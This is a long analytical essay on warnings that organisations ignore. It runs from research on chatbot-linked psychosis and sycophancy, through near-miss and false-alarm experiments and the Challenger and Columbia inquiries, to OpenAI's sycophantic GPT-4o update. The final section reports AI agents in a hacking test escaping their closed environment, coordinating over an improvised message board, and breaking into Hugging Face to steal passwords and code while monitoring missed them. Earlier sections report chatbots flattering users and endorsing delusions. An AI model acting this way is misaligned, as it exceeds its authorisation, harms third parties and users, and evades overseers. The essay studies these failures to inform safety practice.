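In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a condition in which someone loses touch with reality. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and few users understand how the program works, so it is easy to imagine paranoid explanations. Østergaard had no patients to report, and Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as calling the idea a "gut feeling"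 he had after trying the programs.

Østergaard later proposed a more specific mechanism, which he summarises in *Chatbots and delusions*. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. If someone mentions a slightly odd belief, the chatbot may support it, so the person returns with a stranger one, and so on.

Doctors began to describe patients who fitted this account. *You’re Not Crazy* reports on a 26-year-old woman, with no history of psychosis, who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later while using chatbots heavily again. When an illness returns along with its suspected cause, that is usually good evidence that the suspicion is right, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic drugs and restarted the stimulants she had been taking before her first episode.

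Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose chatbot contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered his illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can have a physical cause.

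By then families had begun to sue. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after using chatbots, and seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, the maker of the chatbot Setzer had used, agreed to settle claims from several families, so no court decided what had caused the deaths in those cases.

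The teenagers who died could be identified and had grieving parents, so their deaths gave campaigners the kind of scandal that Wilson thought they needed. Officials therefore reacted much faster than they had to the harms of lead. A small rise in depression among hundreds of millions of users would have no such advocates, even if it did more harm in total.

### Counting the people affected

OpenAI, the company with the most data, published some of it in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

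Those figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide each year, and many of them now use chatbots. OpenAI also warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will flag some healthy people. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would amount to about 0.05% of users, most of the share reported for psychosis and mania. The system would also miss anyone who hid their symptoms. OpenAI gave one estimate for each condition and no earlier ones for comparison, so nobody can tell whether either share was rising.

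Østergaard's group searched the hospital notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful, and for 11 of them the possible harm involved delusions. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard thinks there are many more cases, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots.

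For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened a psychosis. The Danish share for delusions alone is similar, at 0.020%. The Tennessee figure's agreement with OpenAI's, which Bergson and colleagues point out, means very little because the two count different things. The Tennessee study counted, over more than three years, patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, while OpenAI counted everyone who showed signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause.

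Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who used chatbots without apparent harm. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask more about recent habits when a patient first falls ill. Only three of the 28 seemed to have been healthy until a chatbot set off their symptoms, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. These cases are better evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness than that they make healthy people psychotic.

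The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* whether chatbots were driving people mad or attracting people who were already ill. He estimated the yearly rate at 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on how strictly one defines the condition. The higher figure equals the increase in the imaginary example, and would mean 100,000 people a year among a billion users.

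The support group Human Line Project collected a larger set of cases by asking people to submit them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these reports, about half of them from relatives, partners, friends and others. They judged that 102 described delusions and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Because people chose to report harm and nobody checked their accounts, Morrin and colleagues call the work preliminary signal detection. The harm often began in mid-2025, around when OpenAI admitted that one version of ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, but chatbot use was also growing then.

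### What researchers know about cause

Surveys of the general population avoid some of these selection problems. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. Daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The link appeared for personal use but not for work or school use. Perlis and colleagues say that AI may cause depression, depressed people may turn to AI, or neither may be true. A larger survey would measure the link more precisely but would not show which of these is true.

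The same difficulty affects Buck and Maheux's (2026) survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Among chatbot users, 22% of those with signs of elevated psychosis risk used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The difference could be because heavy use brings on symptoms, or because lonely and troubled people turn to chatbots for company.

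One survey suggests a more concentrated harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some respondents may have counted any reply that discussed self-harm, so researchers should check the answers against chat logs. Even if only a tenth of the reports are accurate, the problem is common enough for a fairly small study to find.

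Experiments have shown more clearly how chatbots respond than how they affect their users. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a test in which researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts written as if by someone with psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high after psychotic prompts as after neutral ones. A newer paid version did better overall, but still much worse on the psychotic prompts than on the neutral ones.

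The same behaviour appears in real conversations. Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The study selected severe cases in which users showed signs of delusion, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

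*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses chat logs to test Østergaard's idea of a spiral. It compares a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other with one in which only the user influences the chatbot. The two-way model fits much better, so knowing what the chatbot has just written makes a user's delusional messages easier to predict. We would expect this if chatbots feed delusions, but a person in a worsening episode might have written much the same things in a diary.

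The direct way to test whether chatbots cause harm is to randomly assign people to use one or not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This is useful evidence about the average user, but even if none of roughly 90 chatbot users became psychotic in three weeks, the true risk could still be catastrophically high, at up to about 3%.

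A trial of ordinary size can't detect a small rise in psychosis. Around 27 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so researchers would need about six million people in each group to detect a 10% rise. No university could recruit that many, but six million is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to a random subset of its users first and compare them with the rest. It would still need a way to learn, with users' consent, who became ill, because a drop in worrying messages might only show that people had stopped writing them, not that fewer were ill.

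Researchers have shown that chatbots often endorse delusions, and doctors have good reason to think that this has made some patients worse. But researchers have not shown that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, or that they have increased the number of people who become psychotic or kill themselves. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. That is right if proof requires a comparison group, but the experiments and case reports are enough to meet a lower standard, such as reasonable grounds for concern.

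### Was the 2023 warning discounted?

Østergaard's first warning was an argument unsupported by cases. Declining to restrict chatbots in 2023 did not amount to discounting it, because a plausible guess did not justify restricting a product with many uses. But it was reason enough to find out whether he was right. Giving a chatbot 79 psychotic prompts and asking two clinicians to rate the replies requires neither a large budget nor access to a company's secrets. Psychiatrists could have started asking patients about chatbots at the same time.

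Very few people did either before 2025. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots with simulated users. It is fairer to say that most of the medical profession left the warning untested than that they discounted it, because researchers have many hypotheses to choose from and don't have to drop other work because of an editorial.

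OpenAI had more reason to look, but it did not say until October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Clinicians found that its newly updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations than an older model, so the company could make progress once it worked on the problem. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards could break down in long conversations, which is where one would expect a spiral to develop. Without the company's records, outsiders can't tell whether people there knew of Østergaard's editorial and decided not to test for the problem, which would be discounting his warning, or never heard of it, which would be institutional ignorance.

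Governments had the least excuse for not collecting data once the cases appeared. Burns (2025), in *Europe's Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health*, criticized the European Union for not gathering basic information about who was using chatbots and what harm they might do, although it had a warning system for threats to health. He also took Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases to mean that overreaction was hardly a risk, which the count can't show. His case for collecting data doesn't need that claim, because the data would be worth having even if the alarm proved false.

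### Benefits that nobody counts

Defenders of chatbots can reply that diffuse benefits are just as easy to overlook. If a chatbot reduced an illness from 110 cases per 100,000 to 100, researchers would need the same 1.65 million people in each group to detect the change. Someone who sleeps better after talking to a chatbot at night won't appear in hospital records or in letters to an attorney general. The Danish researchers found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company, almost as many as the 38 with possible harm.

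Experiments provide evidence of some benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, though the comparison group was only on a waiting list. Psychologists have also found that talking to an AI system can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, which is nearly the reverse of what Østergaard feared. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments designed to find out why, and raises the possibility that some participants gave up only a particular piece of evidence and kept the belief. A chatbot instructed to argue against a false belief is also very different from one that tends to agree with its user.

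The reply is correct about the statistics, but less so about the politics. Companies profit from a chatbot's benefits and can pay for studies of them, while nobody earns money by discovering a small rise in depression. Users can also notice many of the benefits and keep using the product because of them. But heavy use doesn't prove that a chatbot is beneficial, because some people use chatbots compulsively.

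Benefits to some chatbot users can hide harms to others in a population average. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes many of the benefits as real but warns that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis. If chatbots prevented as many suicides as they caused, even a study of millions would find no difference in suicide rates between users and non-users. Researchers would have to look separately at the people most at risk, such as those with a history of psychosis, to find out whether chatbots were harming some users while helping others.

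## Experiments on near misses, false alarms and silence in groups

A population study can show that a warning was right, but not why the people who received it did nothing. An official may have ignored a memo because they had been lucky the last time, were tired of false alarms, or didn't want to be the only person in the office raising concerns. Experimenters can separate these explanations by presenting similar people with the same danger and changing one thing at a time.

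### Near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including business students, NASA staff and contractors, to judge the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager, who was short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a review by colleagues. In one version of the story, the spacecraft worked. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three.

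In a second experiment, participants steered an imaginary rover across Mars and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was likely. A storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms undamaged. In a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*, they and Peter Madsen reported that three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

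Both groups still put the risk at 40%, but the participants who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with it. Taking comfort from a lucky escape can be reasonable. If the risk really were 40% each time, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so a driver who had managed it might fairly suspect that the figure was too high. These participants did not reason this way, because they did not lower their estimate.

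A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss that they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions after one that they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Someone whose house has survived three hurricanes undamaged may conclude that the house is strong. If a tree crushed their empty car during one of those hurricanes, they can more easily see how much depended on luck.

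Given the 2012 results, AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. The research still suggests that a company should be careful how it describes its near misses. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records, and the company recovers them from a copy that an engineer, Priya, happened to make that morning. "No data were lost" and "we would have lost everything if Priya had been on holiday" are both true, but staff who read the second are more likely to fix the problem.

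### False alarms

AIHA adds that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms. Many officials worry that too many false alarms will teach the public to ignore real ones. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this by telling volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelling it and then threatening them again. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he reported that they showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. But people can take shelter without being frightened, so later researchers measured what people did.

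In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads for a night cost $1,000 in imaginary money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer, which the researchers had set to recommend salt at different chances of frost. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives detailed results for 354 students, who each made 60 decisions.

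| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts missed | Average trust (1–6) | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

In the last column, 1.00 means that students acted in line with the advice no more often than students who never saw it. Trust rose by less than half a point as false alarms became rarer. The students who heard the fewest false alarms trusted the computer most but ignored its advice, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Every reduction in false alarms came with more missed frosts, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. It also tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates, all above half.

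Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost, and this helped them more than a modest cut in false alarms did. When the computer used the 20% rule, the average expected cost was $1,050 a night for students who didn't see the probability and $991 for those who did. The lowest possible cost was $920. Under the 30% rule, which had fewer false alarms, students who didn't see the probability still averaged $1,033, and the $17 improvement could easily be due to chance.

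Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger benefit from probabilities when they paid 240 students according to their results. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens, knowing that the loss would happen in about half the rounds. If avoiding the risk cost 75 tokens, they would therefore do best to pay only when the forecast was unusually bad. In those rounds, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for students who saw only a recommendation to pay and 22% for students with no forecast. When the forecast favoured taking the risk, the plain recommendation worked slightly better. Students who saw it took the risk 86% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw the probability.

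Students also became less likely to act on an unusual forecast as earlier forecasts turned out wrong. Bolton and Katok's statistical model implies that, for students with the same amount of experience, ten wrong forecasts would cut the odds of acting on such a forecast by about 42% if students saw probabilities and by about 61% if they saw only recommendations. The wrong forecasts include those that failed to predict a loss, so these figures reflect a general loss of credibility, not just the effect of false alarms. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the recommendations were worked out did not make up for leaving out the probability.

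An unexpected frost in these games cost students a few dollars at most, but a tornado can kill people who ignore a warning. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. A local rate one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The analysis controlled for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. But places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons.

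In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm rate in people's home counties did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. In the first two surveys, people estimated the rate at 39% on average, when it was about 87%, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual rate. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens.

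These surveys are weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect because false alarm rates were so high almost everywhere. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. An earlier national survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues describe, found that people were less likely to act where the actual false alarm rate was higher, although they couldn't estimate it either. This could happen if each needless trip to the cellar makes people slightly less likely to go the next time, even if they don't keep count.

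The effect is probably real but modest, and it isn't a good reason to withhold a well-founded warning. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by changing how readily it issued warnings, because the benefits of fewer false alarms and of earlier warnings roughly cancelled out. People may also be more forgiving than officials fear. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, participants said they mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though they may not act as they said they would.

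### The smoke-filled room

When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a tornado warning, 443 of them said that no one else was doing anything. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had studied this reaction in 1968 by having students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

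Eight groups is a small number, but many later experiments found that people are slower to help when others are present. In 2011 the psychologist Peter Fischer and his colleagues combined studies of more than 7,000 people and confirmed the effect, but found it was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. The smoke was ambiguous, and students who stayed in the room said afterwards they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam.

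The two main explanations for the students' silence are that they suspected a fire but were afraid of looking foolish, and that they took the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second. The difference matters for preventing such silences, because people who are embarrassed need assurance that nobody will laugh at them, whereas people who have misread the situation need someone to tell them what the smoke might be.

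### A fire alarm for AI

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, prefers the first explanation. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but he argues that people leave the building when they hear one mainly because they know everybody else has heard it too, so nobody will think them cowardly.

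He predicted that nothing would play this role for AGI, because people could always argue about what a new development meant. When a computer does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than we thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

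Yudkowsky thinks experts can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers can resolve by common sense. Language models scored above 90% on a standard set of these in 2019, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

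The researcher Katja Grace (2021) thinks the essay gets fire alarms wrong. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people stayed in their seats with the actors even though a real fire alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester in 1979 were in the restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave their meals. Grace suspects that alarms work mostly because they wake people who are asleep, or because someone in authority orders everyone out.

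She also argues that people often become concerned about a danger without a single decisive event. Worries about climate change and about combining DNA from different species grew as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking up early. On this view, fear of looking foolish slows the response to a danger but doesn't stop it.

The history of CFCs gives each of them some support. The United States first restricted CFCs on the basis of a theory, but countries agreed to binding international cuts only after scientists discovered the ozone hole, which was something close to a fire alarm.

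Grace is more right than Yudkowsky about public discussion of AI. In the smoke-filled room experiment, people soon took each other's silence as a sign of safety, but people have been arguing loudly about AI for years. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement offered no new evidence of the danger, but it made the subject much less embarrassing to raise. Yudkowsky was right, though, that the arguments would continue however capable AI became.

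Grace's most practical suggestion is to write cautious rules well before they are needed. Someone who decides in January that a certain test result will delay a product doesn't look frightened, and the person who enforces the rule in June is only following instructions. Google's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks could work this way if crossing it commits the company to act.

### From students to AI companies

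Most participants in these experiments were students making low-stakes or hypothetical decisions. Participants in Bolton and Katok's study earned $17 on average. An engineer who reports a problem at an AI company may delay a product worth billions and damage their career, which could make silence far more tempting than it was for the students. But real danger might also make people more careful than they were in the experiments.

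Stating probabilities is the best-tested remedy for the cry-wolf effect, but it may be hard to use for AI. The students in Bolton and Katok's experiment could learn to trust the probabilities because they were correct and every round ended with a result. People who warn about AI usually have no sound basis for a number and may wait years to learn whether they were right. A made-up probability of 5% could lose credibility as easily as a warning with no probability. Probabilities are more useful for repeated events, such as a monitoring system's alerts about an AI agent, because a company can check how many of the alerts rated at 5% turned out to be real.

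The near-miss findings probably apply to AI companies more directly, since some of the participants worked for NASA and managers everywhere judge colleagues by results. But judging a fictional manager takes a few minutes and has no consequences. Few experiments have tested how AI staff or officials respond to AI incidents, although a simple one would cost little. A company could give two groups of engineers the same incident report with different endings, one saying that the safeguards had worked and the other explaining how they had nearly failed, and count how many in each group asked for an investigation.

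## Inquiries into warnings that stopped inside organisations

An experiment of that kind could show how engineers tend to react to a near miss, but it takes an inquiry to explain why a particular warning at a particular company had no effect. Investigators collect memos, logs and minutes, question the people involved, and work out who knew what, when they knew it, and what they decided. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission interviewed more than 160 people and gathered almost 6,300 documents. It identified which engineers had objected to the launch the evening before, who had overruled them, and which senior officials never heard about the argument.

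Outsiders usually can't tell whether an organisation discounted a warning, rejected it for good reasons or never passed it to anyone in charge, because in all three cases they see only that it didn't act. An inquiry can often find out. But inquiries follow disasters, so investigators already know which memo mattered and seldom read the memos about dangers that never arrived.

### Turner's incubation period

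Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read 84 official reports on accidents in Britain for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Before most of the disasters, often for years, nobody had noticed or understood events that did not fit what people believed about the danger. Turner called this the incubation period. It ended only when an event was too dramatic to explain away.

In October 1966, a heap of coal mine waste slid down a hillside onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps above the village had slid before, and in 1963 a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The Board's managers worried about accidents underground but had no policy on waste heaps.

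Turner examined what had kept people from recognising such signals. One obstacle was a fixed idea of which dangers mattered, as at the Coal Board. Organisations also dismissed complaints from outsiders. Eleven people died in 1968 when a train hit a heavy road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire. The haulage firm had complained to British Railways after an earlier near miss at a similar crossing and received a dismissive answer. Turner also described "decoys", well-defined problems that draw attention away from a vaguer, more serious one. People in Aberfan thought the danger came from a wet, fine waste called tailings, so they felt safer when the Coal Board stopped tipping it.

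Turner studied only accidents bad enough to have an official inquiry. Most large organisations probably have unanswered complaints and unread memos at any moment, and most are not about to have a disaster. His list of obstacles helps investigators decide where to look after an accident, but managers can't use it to predict one.

### *Challenger*, 1981 to 1986

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work, took this seriously and tested rings with much deeper damage. Because these rings still sealed and each joint had a backup ring, the engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable.

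The damage returned on later flights, and each time the engineers repeated the analysis and reached the same conclusion. By April 1985 gas had burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from their own safety expectations because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each case looked only slightly worse than the one before. The damage was alarming compared with the original design, which allowed for none, but the engineers had stopped making that comparison. Unlike the participants in the near-miss experiments, who simply took comfort from lucky escapes, the engineers also had test results to support them.

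In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned a vice-president in writing that without urgent work on the booster seals, a shuttle and its crew could be lost. The company set up a small team to work on the seals, but the team had trouble getting the help it needed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, Thiokol's engineers spoke with NASA by telephone. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, because cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers left the line to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to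 take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and half an hour later the company recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and the rings between the main sections had suffered damage on seven of them. The engineers looked only at flights with damage and left out the other 16. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much.

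| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 65°F (18°C)** | 4 | 4 |
| **65°F or above** | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance (35 ÷ 8,855) that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. Analysts published this comparison after the accident, when they knew what to look for, but the figures were already on file before it and the calculation takes a few minutes.

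The commission blamed poor communication and managers who had overruled their engineers. Vaughan also suspected at first that managers had broken the rules to keep to their schedule, but she concluded from the records that nobody had. In July 1985, for instance, Marshall formally restricted launches because of the seals, and Mulloy then lifted the restriction before each flight. This was normal procedure and he had done the paperwork, although it looked like a cover-up. The rules also did not require him to tell his superiors about an objection that Thiokol had withdrawn. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers with people who followed the rules more strictly would not have saved the crew.

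Vaughan's account explains why NASA accepted damage for years better than it explains the decision on the evening before the launch. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that it was safe to fly, but Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove that evening that it was unsafe. Even if the managers followed every rule, this demand was unreasonable, because nobody could have proved the danger by the next morning.

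### *Columbia*, 2003

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

NASA's design rules prohibited foam from coming off the external tank and striking the shuttle. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA's managers had gradually come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. Three months before Columbia's final launch, a large piece had hit one of the boosters on another flight, and NASA had kept flying while it looked into the cause.

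While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for military images of the wing but got none, partly because managers could find no formal requirement for them. The engineers were expected to show that there was a problem before they could get the images they needed to show it. The board wrote that the engineers had been put in the position of having to prove the shuttle unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been before the *Challenger* accident, and that NASA had never corrected the organisational causes of that accident.

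This was a striking confirmation of Vaughan's theory, but not an independent one, because she worked with the board's staff on the chapter comparing the two accidents. The counts of foam damage and the three requests do not depend on her interpretation, and they show that NASA was again accepting damage its own rules forbade, 17 years after an inquiry had described in detail what was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

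AI companies have begun to publish inquiries of their own. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the decision in early May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

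Much like Boisjoly, the testers were relying on experience and a bad feeling when they spoke to people who had numbers. The decision is understandable, because testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine, though OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

But the favourable numbers were poor evidence against this concern. People tend to like flattery, so an overly flattering model would probably do well in a trial that measured whether users liked it. The automated tests did not check for sycophancy, although OpenAI already knew of the danger, since its guidelines for its models discouraged it. It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI discounted the warning. A proportionate response would have been to ask the testers what exactly felt wrong and delay the release for a few days to check. The company has since promised to let such concerns block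 a release even when the numbers look good.

### The breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

The following year OpenAI missed a more serious set of warnings. In July 2026 it was testing how well two of its models could hack, using practice tasks in a closed computing environment. AI agents running on the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained passwords and downloaded private code. Nobody had told them to do this. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

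| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board | The test did not need to stop |
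| **4–6 July** | The internal service that held the message board failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Take the service offline, cut off the agents' access and rebuild it |
| **7 July** | No new signal | Resume the hacking tests |
| **11–13 July** | Nobody noticed the breach of Hugging Face | None |
| **19–20 July** | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the breach | Stop the tests and tell Hugging Face |

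Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert even the researchers running the tests.

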